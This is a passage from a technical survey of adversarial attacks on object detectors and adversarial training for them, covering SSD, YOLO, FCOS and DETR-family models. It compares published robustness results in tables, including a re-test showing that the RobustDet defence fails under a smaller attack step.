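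False detections also add work for NMS, which compares boxes in pairs. Twenty boxes above the score threshold form 190 pairs, while 10,000 boxes form about 50 million. The Daedalus attack uses large numbers of false boxes to corrupt the detections. Phantom Sponges, an attack on YOLO detectors, adds phantom boxes to slow NMS down while preserving the real detections. AP is calculated from the final detections and does not include the time taken to produce them, so a good AP under attack does not rule out such a slowdown.

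### Choosing the more damaging perturbation

Zhang and Wang trained SSD against attacks on its class loss and its box loss, whose gradients partly conflict. For each image x in a batch, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Add random noise within the budget ε to get a starting image x̃.
2. Take one step of size ε that raises the class loss, x_cls = clip(x̃ + ε · sign(∇L_cls)).
3. From the same x̃, take one step of size ε that raises the box loss, x_box = clip(x̃ + ε · sign(∇L_box)).
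4. Compute the total loss on both images and keep the one with the higher value.
5. Update the weights to reduce the total loss on that image.

Each step uses the gradient of only one loss, so the two gradients can't cancel. The comparison in step 4 determines which attack matters more for that image.

Zhang and Wang compared this method with three simpler ones on PASCAL VOC at ε = 8. They trained every SSD from scratch. The last two columns show attacks they did not use in training: DAG, which changes class scores, and R-AP, which changes object scores and boxes.

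| Loss attacked in training | Clean AP50 | Classification attack | Regression attack | DAG | R-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Class | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Box | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Total | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Worse of class and box | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

Training on the class loss alone protects against the regression attack, and training on the box loss alone protects against the classification attack. This is plausible because the two branches share their features. Under the classification attack, the selection rule scores 10.8 points higher than training on the total loss, which looked like good evidence that the conflicting gradients mattered.

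The advantage disappeared when Li and colleagues later trained SSD with the same method and tested it with their stronger 20-step attack. The model reached an AP50 of 19.6 under the classification attack, compared with 20.7 for ordinary adversarial training on the total loss, and class-weighted training did about as well. Their SSDs had already learned to detect objects in clean images before adversarial training began. With this pretraining, ordinary adversarial training kept a clean AP50 of 54.8, far above the 38.7 in Zhang and Wang's experiment, so the original baseline may have been undertrained.

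Zhang and Wang's other experiments allow a rough comparison of SSD and YOLOv3, since both used a DarkNet-53 backbone. On PASCAL VOC, SSD scored 26.2 under DAG and 46.6 under R-AP, while YOLOv3 scored 27.6 and 44.3. On COCO, YOLOv3 led by 21.5 to 18.8 under R-AP, but it also led by 24.0 to 20.9 on clean images and used larger inputs (416 by 416 pixels, compared with 300 by 300). A separate objectness score made no clear difference in these tests. However, the tests did not include an attack on YOLO's full objectness loss, the type of attack to which Choi and Tian found YOLOv4 most vulnerable.

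### Adding objectness to the training attack

Choi and Tian extended the selection rule to three candidates by adding a single-step attack on objectness. Each weight update reduces the total loss across the clean image and the most damaging of the three altered images. They trained with ε = 4, starting from a YOLOv4 backbone pre-trained on COCO.

To explain why objectness might help, they plotted altered versions of one KITTI image, each made by attacking the class, box or objectness loss. The class and box versions formed separate groups, and the objectness versions overlapped with both. They concluded that an objectness attack is more likely to affect all three outputs. A two-dimensional plot of one image is weak evidence for this, but the attack results above also support it.

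They then attacked the trained detectors' objectness loss with ten PGD steps at ε = 4. The table gives AP50 under this attack.

| Loss attacked in training | KITTI | COCO_traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Box | 37.9 | 33.2 |
| Class | 39.3 | 31.7 |
| Objectness | 49.4 | 33.3 |
| Total | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| Worse of class and box | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Worst of all three | 42.3 | 34.8 |

Even the detectors trained on class or box attacks gained about ten points. These attacks did not target objectness, but they still caused objectness errors, which the weight update reduced.

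The evidence for training on objectness attacks comes mainly from KITTI, where using them alone gave the best result by seven points. On COCO_traffic, all six trained detectors are within about three points of one another, and the three-way choice beats ordinary training on the total loss by only 0.2. Choi and Tian suggest that the class and box gradients conflict more on KITTI, so focusing on either one hurts the other.

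The detector trained on objectness attacks also had an advantage because it was tested on the same attack. An attack on the total loss gave almost the same score, 48.8 on KITTI, but for YOLOv4 that attack is nearly identical to one on objectness. The comparison also omits the trained detectors' AP50 on clean images, so it does not show how much clean accuracy was lost for each gain.

### Separate statistics for clean and altered images

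*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) uses adversarial images mainly to improve the ordinary accuracy of EfficientDet, another single-stage detector with anchors. Its method, Det-AdvProp, keeps Zhang and Wang's choice between a class attack and a box attack but changes batch normalization. Batch normalization rescales a network's features using their mean and variance, which differ between clean and altered images.

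Det-AdvProp therefore gives the network two sets of batch normalization layers. Clean images pass through the main set and altered images through an auxiliary set. Both kinds of image use the same remaining weights. Training reduces the sum of the two losses. Det-AdvProp discards the auxiliary set after training, so the finished detector is no larger or slower than before.

COCO's main metric, AP, rose by 0.3 to 1.1 points on clean images, depending on detector size. The largest version in the main comparison, EfficientDet-D5, improved from 51.3 to 51.8. AP rose by 0.8 to 3.8 points on images with natural corruptions such as motion blur, and by 0.2 to 1.3 points on PASCAL VOC, which the detectors had not trained on.

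Chen and colleagues also tried a third set of layers, so that class attacks and box attacks each had a separate set. This gave the best results on corrupted images but lowered clean accuracy. The final design favours clean accuracy, and the finished detector uses only statistics from clean images. Gains against blur are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform under PGD.

### The RobustDet result and its re-test

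In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin trained an adversarially robust SSD for a few more steps on either clean or altered images and measured the loss on the other kind. In both cases, the loss rose on most of the images measured. They blamed this conflict for the large drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

Their detector, RobustDet, is an SSD that changes its own weights to suit the image. A small network, the discriminator, examines the image first and produces a list of proportions π₁ to π_M. Each adaptive convolution layer stores M versions of its weights and combines them:

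θ = Σ π_i · θ_i

Training pushes the proportions for clean and altered images apart, so the two pass through different weights. An optional part trains the features of an altered image to contain enough information to reconstruct the clean image.

*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* tests RobustDet on PASCAL VOC. Without its optional part, RobustDet reached an AP50 of 75.4 on clean images, only 2.1 points below an ordinary SSD, and 41.5 under the classification attack at ε = 8. With the optional part, it reached 45.9 under the same attack. The paper lists Zhang and Wang's method at 48.0 on clean images and 29.1 under this attack. RobustDet remained robust when Dong and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps from one to 20.

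Li and colleagues downloaded RobustDet's released code and trained weights and repeated the classification attack with the same budget of 8, changing only the step size from ε to ε/4. AP50 fell from 41.5 to 0.7. It was 3.9 under the regression attack and 1.0 under the combined attack. RobustDet did slightly worse than an undefended SSD on all three attacks.

The defence had seemed to work because the discriminator detected only large perturbations. With a step size of ε, the first step changes almost every pixel value by the full 8, so the discriminator classifies the image as altered and the detector switches to its robust weights. Li and colleagues found that several small updates could easily bypass the discriminator. After a step of 2, the image is probably still classified as clean, so the detector keeps its weights for clean images, which have little robustness. Later steps can then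 raise the detection loss while keeping the image classified as clean, because the attack's gradient passes through both networks.

Adding more steps of the same size could not reveal this, because every version of the test began with a large jump. Dong and colleagues had foreseen that an attack might target the discriminator and had trained it to be harder to confuse, but they tested that protection against too narrow a range of attacks. In hindsight, the high clean score was also a warning, because the other adversarially trained SSDs in these comparisons lost at least 18 points on clean images. A detector that switches to ordinary weights for images it classifies as clean can avoid that loss without being robust.

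Three years after the re-test first appeared, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still follows the original numbers in describing RobustDet as more accurate than Zhang and Wang's method and class-weighted training on both clean and altered images.

### Batch normalization and Lipschitz constraints

*LipSSD*, from July 2026, repeats Zhang and Wang's method on SSD with a different perturbation budget. It limits the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. SSD's input has 270,000 values, so an ℓ2 budget of 5 spread evenly would change each by about 2.5/255. An attack may instead concentrate the budget on a few regions, so the results can't be compared directly with the earlier scores at ε = 8.

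The paper's main proposal is to limit how quickly the detector's output can change. A network g has a Lipschitz constant L if

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

for every image x and change δ. A small L means that a small perturbation can have only a small effect. LipSSD replaces SSD's convolution layers with versions whose constant is 1, except in the branch that predicts boxes. For PASCAL VOC, the paper also uses a scaled version with a looser limit and better clean accuracy.

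The next table gives AP50 on PASCAL VOC at an ℓ2 budget of 5. The training attacks raised the class or box loss. Training did not include DAG or the last three attacks, which fabricate objects, make them vanish or change their labels.

| Detector | Clean | Class | Box | DAG | Fabricate | Vanish | Mislabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, no defence | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
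| SSD with batch normalization, adversarially trained | 46.6 | 7.5 | 24.9 | 11.1 | 22.5 | 21.9 | 30.3 |
| SSD without batch normalization, adversarially trained | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| Scaled LipSSD, no adversarial training | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| Scaled LipSSD, adversarially trained | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

The SSD without batch normalization is better in every column, by 17.5 points on clean images. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' view that clean and altered images need different statistics. But the version with batch normalization followed Zhang and Wang's original training procedure, and the optimizer may also have differed between the two, so batch normalization may not explain the whole gap. Changing the training setup made a larger difference than any of the attack-selection rules above.

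Adversarially trained SSDs resist fabrication and vanishing attacks about equally well. Hard-negative mining, which leaves most background boxes out of the loss, evidently didn't make the detectors especially prone to false detections, at least under this fabrication attack.

Adding Lipschitz constraints to adversarial training improved the detector's score against all four attacks not used in training, by 15.3 points for mislabelling, 5.2 for DAG, 3.6 for fabrication and 1.6 for vanishing. The constraints lowered the score by 2.9 points on clean images and 3.6 under the classification attack. They mainly prevent labels from changing, as expected, since they apply to the class branch and not the box branch. Training took about twice as long, but the trained detector runs as fast as an ordinary SSD.

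### Random patches in place of adversarial training

Adversarial training can fail when a detector has little training data. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, fine-tuned YOLOv3 to find cars in aerial images, using 780 training images from one street. Their attacker can't change the whole image but can put a printed patch on a car's roof. They found adversarial fine-tuning highly unstable, with poor results in every setting.

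ARMOR trains with random patches instead of adversarial ones. It places a patch of random pixels on each car and, in some phases, paints everything outside the true boxes black. The main measure is the average objectness on real cars, where 0.5 is the usual threshold for a detection. A patch designed against the fine-tuned detector reduced its average from 0.96 to 0.14. ARMOR's average fell from 0.92 to 0.62 under a patch designed against it, and to 0.48 under the strongest variant Wang and colleagues tried.

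They also tested YOLOv11n, a much smaller and newer detector, but only with a patch designed using YOLOv3. Under this patch, YOLOv11n's average confidence was 0.55 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.68 with ARMOR. An attacker without access to the deployed detector might do no better, but the result does not show how well YOLOv11n would resist an attack that uses its own gradients.

### Do anchors help or hurt?

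The rule that assigns targets to predictions could make adversarial training easier by keeping the targets fixed while the attack changes the image. This benefit doesn't depend on anchors, because FCOS has it too. Anchors also don't necessarily give an attacker more boxes to work with. FCOS makes more predictions than SSD for the street photograph, although SSD shrinks the image first.

*LipSSD* allows a comparison on images because it tests undefended versions of SSD and FCOS with similar VGG backbones. It tests them on KITTI and on LARD, which contains images of runways seen from approaching aircraft. The table gives AP50 at an ℓ2 budget of 1.

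| Detector | Dataset | Clean | Class | Box | Fabricate | Vanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | KITTI | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 21.1 | 32.7 |
| FCOS | KITTI | 78.7 | 35.1 | 36.9 | 44.1 | 57.5 |
| SSD | LARD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| FCOS | LARD | 96.5 | 16.0 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

FCOS, which has no anchors, is more robust than SSD under every attack on KITTI. On LARD, it does better under three attacks but worse under the vanishing attack. FCOS also has a feature pyramid and a centre-ness score, which SSD lacks, so its lead may have nothing to do with anchors. With Lipschitz constraints on both detectors, the gap on KITTI shrinks to less than four points under every attack, but FCOS remains far ahead on LARD.

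None of the adversarial training experiments above isolates the effect of anchors. Zhang and Wang's four detectors all have them, Choi and Tian changed the attacked loss within one detector, and ARMOR changed the training images. A controlled test would compare FCOS with a version that has a single square anchor at each location, keeping the backbone, feature pyramid and loss the same and training both against the same attack.

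Evidence from three-dimensional detection favours anchors, but it doesn't separate their effect from other design differences. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) attacked four detectors that find objects in laser scans by adding, removing or shifting points. They concluded that detectors without anchors had poor robustness. Only one of the four, PointPillars, has an anchor-based head. It is also an early design with the lowest clean accuracy of the four, and it groups points into vertical pillars. They also found pillar-based detectors less vulnerable to shifted points than high-capacity detectors that divide space into small cubes, as two of the three anchor-free models do. PointPillars' robustness may therefore come from its pillars rather than its anchors.

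## How does one-to-one matching change attack and training in DETR?

DETR matches queries one-to-one with objects using its own predictions, so an attack can change its training targets, but not those of SSD or FCOS. This matching also lets DETR work without NMS, so an attacker cannot target that step.

### Queries and attention

DETR's encoder receives about 600 cells for the street photograph. For each cell, attention computes a score against every cell in the image, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weighted average to update the cell's features. With only three cells, scores of 4, 1 and 1 would give weights of 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05. If an attack lowers the first score to 1, each weight becomes 0.33, so two thirds of the average comes from cells that contributed little before. A disturbance in one corner can therefore affect the whole image in one layer.

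The decoder starts with 100 queries. In each of its six layers, the queries exchange information and then collect features from the encoder's cells. Carion and colleagues found that queries specialize in certain areas and box sizes but not strongly in classes. Their detector found all 24 giraffes in an artificial image, although no training image contained more than 13. Several queries can probably cover the same car, so another may detect it if an attack disables one.

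### The matching cost

For an object i with class c_i and true box b_i, and a query j with predicted box b̂_j, the matching cost is:

cost(i, j) = −p_j(c_i) + λ_iou · L_iou(b_i, b̂_j) + λ_L1 · ‖b_i − b̂_j‖₁

The first term is the negative of the query's predicted probability for the correct class, so higher confidence in that class lowers the total. The last term adds up the errors in the box's centre, width and height, measured as fractions of the image size.

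L_iou is 1 minus the generalized overlap, which is the ordinary IoU minus a penalty. The penalty is the fraction of the smallest box enclosing both boxes that neither of them covers. If a predicted box has the car's size of 200 by 100 pixels but lies 40 pixels to the right, the penalty is zero and L_iou is 0.33. With a shift of 250 pixels, the boxes no longer touch and L_iou is 1.11. L_iou keeps rising with distance, while the ordinary IoU stays at 0.

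The Hungarian algorithm then finds the pairing with the lowest total cost. Suppose λ_iou is 2 and λ_L1 is 5. A query with a car probability of 0.9 and a box 40 pixels off costs −0.03, while one with a probability of 0.6 and a box 10 pixels off costs −0.36. If no other object is involved, DETR assigns the car to the second query, although the first has the higher car probability. An attack can therefore change the pairing by shifting a predicted box slightly, without changing any predicted class.

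Once the pairing σ̂ is fixed, the training loss is:

L = Σ_i [ −log p_σ̂(i)(c_i) + L_box(b_i, b̂_σ̂(i)) ]

L_box stands for the two box terms above. The sum also includes unmatched queries, whose target is "no object". These queries have no box term, and Carion and colleagues divide their class term by ten because there are so many of them. DETR computes this loss after each of its six decoder layers, so it pairs queries with objects six times per training image.

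### Flooding a detector without NMS

Daedalus and Phantom Sponges, the two attacks on NMS described earlier, have no direct target in DETR because it outputs 100 predictions for every image and doesn't compare boxes afterwards.

An attacker can still try to turn the empty slots into false objects, because a gradient attack can interfere with the learned suppression of duplicates. Carion and colleagues located this suppression by running NMS on each decoder layer's output. NMS improved the first layer's predictions, which still contained duplicates, but slightly lowered AP at the last layers because it deleted correct boxes. An attack that disrupted the exchange between queries in later layers might bring the duplicates back.

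An attacker has less reason to create false objects with DETR's loss than with YOLO's. In the earlier YOLO example, false objects could add about 1,000 to the loss before weighting. DETR has only 96 empty queries for the street photograph. Lowering their "no object" probability from 0.99 to 0.9 adds about 0.9, while hiding the four real objects adds about 18. An attack on the full loss is therefore likely to begin mainly by hiding or misclassifying objects.

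Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Steal Now and Attack Later*, tested an attack that causes false detections without access to the detectors' gradients. The attack pastes pieces of other images into a grid over the target image, then reduces the changes until they fit the budget. It succeeds if the detector reports more than 20 additional objects. On 100 COCO images, with pieces also taken from COCO and a large budget of ε = 32, it succeeded on 29 percent of images for DETR, 35 percent for Faster R-CNN, 49 percent for FCOS and 81 percent for YOLOv8.

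These rates are weak evidence that DETR resists flooding, because a low rate can simply mean that the attack suits the detector poorly. The attack treats each grid cell as independent, which Chen, Chen and colleagues think does not suit a detector that relates all parts of an image to each other. The attack also never succeeded against SSD, which they attribute to SSD's difficulty with small objects.

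### When the pairing flips

An example with two objects and two queries shows how re-pairing affects an attack. The example assumes that the loss equals the matching cost. This is a simplification, because DETR's cost uses the class probability and its loss uses the logarithm of that probability. It is reasonable because, as *Hausdorff Distance Matching with Adaptive Query Denoising for Rotated Detection Transformer* (2023) notes, DETR variants commonly use corresponding terms for the cost and the loss. Each cost also includes a constant of 1 to keep it positive, which doesn't affect the choice of pairing.

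| Pair | Cost on the clean image | Cost on the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1 and car | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Query 2 and pedestrian | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Query 1 and pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Query 2 and car | 0.8 | 0.5 |

On the clean image, the correct pairs have a total matching cost of 0.5 and the swapped pairs 1.7, so query 1 is matched to the car and query 2 to the pedestrian. On the altered image, the original pairs have a total of 1.4 and the swapped pairs 1.0, so the matching switches to the swapped pairs and the loss is 1.0 instead of 1.4.

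This means that the loss can fall even as the attacker's perturbation grows. Suppose the costs change at a constant rate between the two columns. The loss rises from 0.5 until the perturbation is three quarters complete, when both pairings cost about 1.18. Then the pairing flips, and the loss falls to 1.0. A PGD step beyond the tie raises the cost of the new pairs, which may push the predictions back towards the old pairing. The attack could then move back and forth across the tie for its remaining steps. DETR's actual loss can also jump at a flip, because the pairing with the lowest matching cost need not have the lowest loss.

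The change in matching also affects what a query learns during training. Query 1 learns to predict the car from the clean photograph but the pedestrian from the altered one. Free adversarial training changes the perturbation at every replay of a batch, so a query could receive several different targets within one batch. The matching could also change separately in any of the six decoder layers.

Matches probably switch between two queries near the same object more often than between two objects. If an attack lowers one query's score for a car, the car may be matched to a neighbouring query with a slightly better prediction. The first query's target then becomes "no object", which its low score already partly satisfies. The weight update strengthens the second query's prediction and trains the first to predict "no object" for a car that it normally detects.

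### Fixing or recomputing the pairing

An attacker can avoid these flips by computing the pairing once on the clean image and keeping it for all PGD steps, which also takes less computation. The attack then has a consistent direction, and in the example the loss rises steadily to 1.4.

But the loss under a fixed pairing can rise without the detections getting worse. If query 1 came to predict the pedestrian perfectly and query 2 the car, the old pairing would give a high loss, yet the detector would return the same two correct boxes. AP doesn't depend on which query produced which box. In the example, the recomputed loss is highest at the tie, so an attack with a fixed pairing would go past the most harmful point to a less harmful one.

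Recomputing the pairing avoids rewarding such harmless swaps, but the changing gradient may keep PGD from finding a strong perturbation. Neither fixed nor recomputed pairing always gives the stronger attack, so a careful test would run both and keep the more harmful result for each image. Reporting only one could make a DETR-style detector seem more robust than it is, much as the weak step size did for RobustDet.

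When the weights are updated, the pairing of queries with objects can again either be kept from the clean image or recomputed on the adversarial one. Keeping it would train each query to find the same object in both images, but it could also force a query to recover an object that another query now detects well. Recomputing it takes the queries' new predictions into account, but a query may then have different targets in the two images.

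Li, Chen and Hu do not say which option they used for DN-DETR. They kept the detectors' default settings wherever possible, so their program probably recomputed the pairing for both the attack and the weight update. Re-pairing evidently does not protect an undefended detector, since DN-DETR still failed almost completely under their attacks. It could matter more after adversarial training, when attacks succeed less easily and a poorly directed gradient is more likely to make them fail.

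### Denoising queries

Pairings are unstable even in ordinary training, because each weight update changes the predictions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *DN-DETR*, blamed this for DETR's slow learning, since the original detector usually needs 500 passes through COCO. They measured the problem with an instability score, which counts the queries whose partner changes from one pass to the next:

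IS = number of queries n for which V_n(now) ≠ V_n(one pass earlier)

V_n is the object paired with query n, or −1 if the query has no object. If two queries swap objects, the score is 2. COCO's validation images contain 7.36 objects on average, so the highest possible average score is 14.72.

DN-DETR adds queries whose targets are known in advance. During training, the program copies each true box, shifts and resizes it at random, and sometimes gives it a wrong class label. The decoder receives these copies as extra queries and learns to restore the original box and label. For a true box of width w and height h, the noise follows these limits:

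|Δx| < λ₁w/2,  |Δy| < λ₁h/2

new width between (1 − λ₂)w and (1 + λ₂)w, and likewise for the height

With both factors at 0.4, a copy of the car's box moves at most 40 pixels sideways and 20 pixels up or down, and its width is between 120 and 280 pixels. Each copy comes from a known object, so the queries made from the copies need no matching. The ordinary queries are still matched, and a mask blocks their access to the copies, which would reveal the true boxes. Training reduces the sum of the losses from the two groups of queries.

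Li, Zhang and colleagues added denoising queries to DAB-DETR and found that the new detector had a lower instability score than the original. Its AP was 1.9 points higher under the same settings, and it needed about half as many training epochs to reach comparable accuracy.

Researchers disagree about how much of this gain comes from steadier pairings. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* that used a trained DETR to supply the pairings for a new one. They report that this helped early in training but made little difference to final accuracy, which suggested that matching was not the main cause of slow learning. The success of denoising doesn't fully settle the question, because the noisy copies also give the decoder an easier task and many more examples.

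Other methods point to the same instability. *Teach-DETR* (2022) lowered the instability score by adding boxes predicted by other trained detectors as extra targets. *Detection Transformer with Stable Matching* (2023) addresses pairings that change from one decoder layer to the next. It trains the class scores of matched queries to reflect how well their boxes fit. Its version of DINO, a later detector in the DETR family, reached an AP of 50.4 after 12 passes through COCO.

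All these measurements come from ordinary training. No published study seems to have measured matching stability under adversarial training, so it remains a hypothesis that attacks make pairings less stable and thereby weaken the training. A simple test would first compute the instability score between a clean image and its attacked copy, instead of between two passes. Training one detector with fixed pairings and another with recomputed ones would then show whether stability affects robustness.

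Denoising queries could help adversarial training because their targets stay correct however much the attack changes the predictions. Even if every ordinary query missed a pedestrian, the decoder would still receive a training example of one. But denoising queries could also weaken the training attack. They require the true boxes, so the finished detector doesn't use them. An attack on the full training loss may therefore use part of its perturbation budget to mislead queries that won't be present when the detector is attacked later.

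Faster learning also makes adversarial training more practical. Carion and colleagues took three days on 16 GPUs to train DETR for 300 epochs, and ten PGD steps per update would extend this to roughly a month. Li, Chen and Hu chose DN-DETR because it converges quickly, and adversarial training with an adversarially pre-trained backbone raised its AP50 under the classification attack to 27.7. Adversarial training can therefore work despite unstable matching, at least with denoising queries, though the original DETR might do worse.

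### Attacks designed for detection transformers

Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, adapted three image classification attacks to four versions of DETR and tested them on COCO and KITTI. They found DETR about as vulnerable as convolutional detectors, even to basic attacks. They also designed an attack that takes one small step against the class predictions, then searches for a perturbation that raises the box errors of the final and intermediate decoder layers while staying as small as possible. DETR's normal training loss already covers all six decoder layers, so PGD on the full loss uses much of the same information.

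The Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient attack (AFOG) covers more recent detectors. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, combine PGD with a map that controls how strongly the attack changes each part of the image:

x_adv = clip(x + A ⊙ P, ε)

P is the perturbation and A is the map. The symbol ⊙ means they are multiplied value by value, and the clipping keeps the total change within ε. A starts at 1 everywhere and P starts at random values. At each step, AFOG computes a gradient for each, then updates P using only the sign of its gradient and A using the normalized size of its gradient. The map therefore grows where changes do more damage. It is part of the attack and separate from the detector's own attention, so AFOG also works on convolutional detectors.

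The vanishing variant of the attack lowers the detector's loss against an empty list of objects, which pushes every query towards "no object". The fabrication variant treats all of the detector's predictions, including the weakest, as definite objects and pushes the detector towards reporting them.

Yahn and colleagues tested all three on 12 detection transformers, using ten steps at ε = 8. The table gives the main COCO AP for eight of these detectors. DINO, ViTDet, Swin-L and EVA use the DINO framework with different backbones.

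| Detector | Clean | AFOG | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The attack's goal matters most for the detectors that seem strongest. DETA's AP is 25.6 under the standard attack but only 3.7 under the vanishing attack. Testing with the standard attack alone would have made DETA look several times as robust as DETR.

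The vanishing attack was stronger than the standard attack on 11 of the 12 detectors. Matching may be part of the reason, because the vanishing attack's target is an empty list, so there are no objects to pair with predictions and the targets cannot change during the attack. But Yahn and colleagues do not explain how the standard attack pairs predictions with objects. One-to-one matching also can't be the whole explanation, because the difference was largest for DETA, which returns to overlap-based assignment and NMS.

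Detectors without NMS are still vulnerable to false detections. The fabrication attack lowered DETR's AP from 42.1 to 9.8, although it was the weakest of the three attacks on DETR.

Yahn and colleagues also compare AFOG with 11 earlier attacks. On DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone, the strongest of these reduced AP to 6.0, but it used a larger budget and more than 3,000 steps. AttentionFool, which attacks the attention mechanism, reduced AP to 21.0. On Swin-L, AFOG reduced AP to 7.3, while the next strongest attack reduced it to 42.3. The figures for the earlier attacks come from other papers, which used different budgets. Seven of those attacks compute their perturbations on a substitute network, while AFOG uses the gradients of the detector it attacks. The large gap on Swin-L therefore mostly reflects the attackers' different access to the detector.

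Compared with a test without the map, including it improved the attack by 15.1 percent on average and 30.6 percent at most. If the average applied to DETR, the attack without the map would leave an AP of about 4.8 instead of 4.1. Ordinary PGD on the class and box losses would then cause nearly all of the drop in AP.

AFOG was about as effective on convolutional detectors. On PASCAL VOC, it lowered the average precision of Faster R-CNN from 67.4 to 2.4, SSD from 76.1 to 0.5 and YOLOv3 from 83.4 to 2.3. TOG, an earlier attack that also uses the detector's own gradients, lowered them to 2.6, 0.9 and 0.6, so AFOG was slightly stronger on Faster R-CNN and SSD but weaker on YOLOv3. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because the benchmark and the detectors' training differ.

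Yahn and colleagues studied how the attack affects DETR's encoder. On a clean image, a point on an elephant had strong attention weights for the rest of the elephant. By the eighth step of the attack, this pattern had disappeared. In two examples where the attack failed, the pattern survived. They call the disappearance "catastrophic forgetting", but the attack doesn't change the detector's parameters, and a clean image would restore the pattern.

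### Are transformers inherently more robust?

Without adversarial training, a transformer head gave no useful protection against the classification attack. DN-DETR's AP50 was 0.2, as close to zero as the convolutional detectors' scores. Attention combines evidence from the whole image, which might compensate for damage in a few places, but an attacker who can change every pixel leaves no undamaged part to rely on.

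DN-DETR has a small lead under the regression attack, possibly because re-pairing can match an object to another query when the attack moves a box. But FCOS does nearly as well with fixed targets, so re-pairing isn't needed to explain the result.

DN-DETR has a convolutional backbone, so its failure left open whether a transformer backbone would help. In the AFOG results, the vanishing attack reduced ViTDet, Swin-L and EVA, which all have transformer backbones, to an AP of 4.1 or less. EVA has more than a billion parameters, about 26 times as many as DETR, so size did not protect it either.

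Transformers can still look robust when the attacker has no access to their gradients. The substitute-network attacks in Yahn and colleagues' comparison left Swin-L with an AP between 42.3 and 50.7. Nazeri and colleagues found that attacks also transfer poorly in the other direction. Perturbations computed on one version of DETR worked well on other versions but had limited effect on Faster R-CNN. These results show that the networks respond to different patterns. The apparent robustness disappears once the attacker can use the detector's own gradients.

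*A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors* (Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues, 2026) tested RT-DETR, a fast DETR-style detector, and YOLO11 on APRICOT, a dataset of photographs containing printed adversarial patches. RT-DETR kept 1,417 correct detections despite the patches, compared with 1,052 for YOLO11, but it also made more classification errors, 406 to YOLO11's 123. APRICOT is older than both detectors, so its makers could not have designed the patches against either one. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the detectors would respond to patches computed on their own gradients. Neither detector had adversarial training.

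## Which kind is most robust after the same adversarial training?

Undefended detectors of all three kinds fail almost completely under attack, so any difference in robustness between the designs can only appear after adversarial training. Few published scores allow this comparison. Winter and colleagues consider a thorough comparison of defences nearly impossible at present, because studies use different datasets and measure accuracy and perturbations in different ways.

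### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

For a fair comparison, the detectors need the same backbone with the same pre-training, because both strongly affect the features that the head receives. They also need images of the same size. SSD shrinks the 200-pixel-wide car in the street photograph to 60 pixels, while Faster R-CNN can work with all 200, which gives it an advantage unrelated to region proposals.

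The training schedule should match too, usually in the number of epochs, or passes through the training images. But equal epochs favour designs that learn quickly. The original DETR usually needs 500 epochs, so comparing it with other detectors after 24 would mostly measure how slowly it learns.

The perturbation budget and attack strength also have to be the same for each detector. RobustDet's AP50 fell from 41.5 to 0.7 when only the attack's step size changed, a far larger drop than any gap between designs in this section. Even identical settings don't guarantee equally strong attacks, because PGD uses the gradient of each detector's own loss, and some losses may produce more effective attacks than others.

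### The matched test on COCO

The backbone study by Li and colleagues comes closest to meeting these conditions. They adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR on COCO's 118,287 training images and tested them on 5,000 other images. They used MMDetection for all three detectors, with the same optimizer, a batch size of 16 and images whose shorter side was generally 800 pixels. Training lasted 24 epochs, which amounts to about six passes through COCO because free adversarial training replays each batch four times.

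The training attack had a budget of ε = 4 and raised the full detection loss. The test attacks had the same budget but took 20 steps of size 1, so they could search more thoroughly than the training attack.

Each detector had three different backbones in turn:

- a standard ResNet-50, pre-trained on clean images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs
- a robust ResNet-50, adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet
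- a robust ConvNeXt-T, a more modern convolutional network of similar size, also adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet

The table gives AP50 for all nine detectors.

| Backbone | Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Regression attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN | 41.2 | 18.6 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | FCOS | 35.6 | 17.7 | 33.9 | 16.6 |
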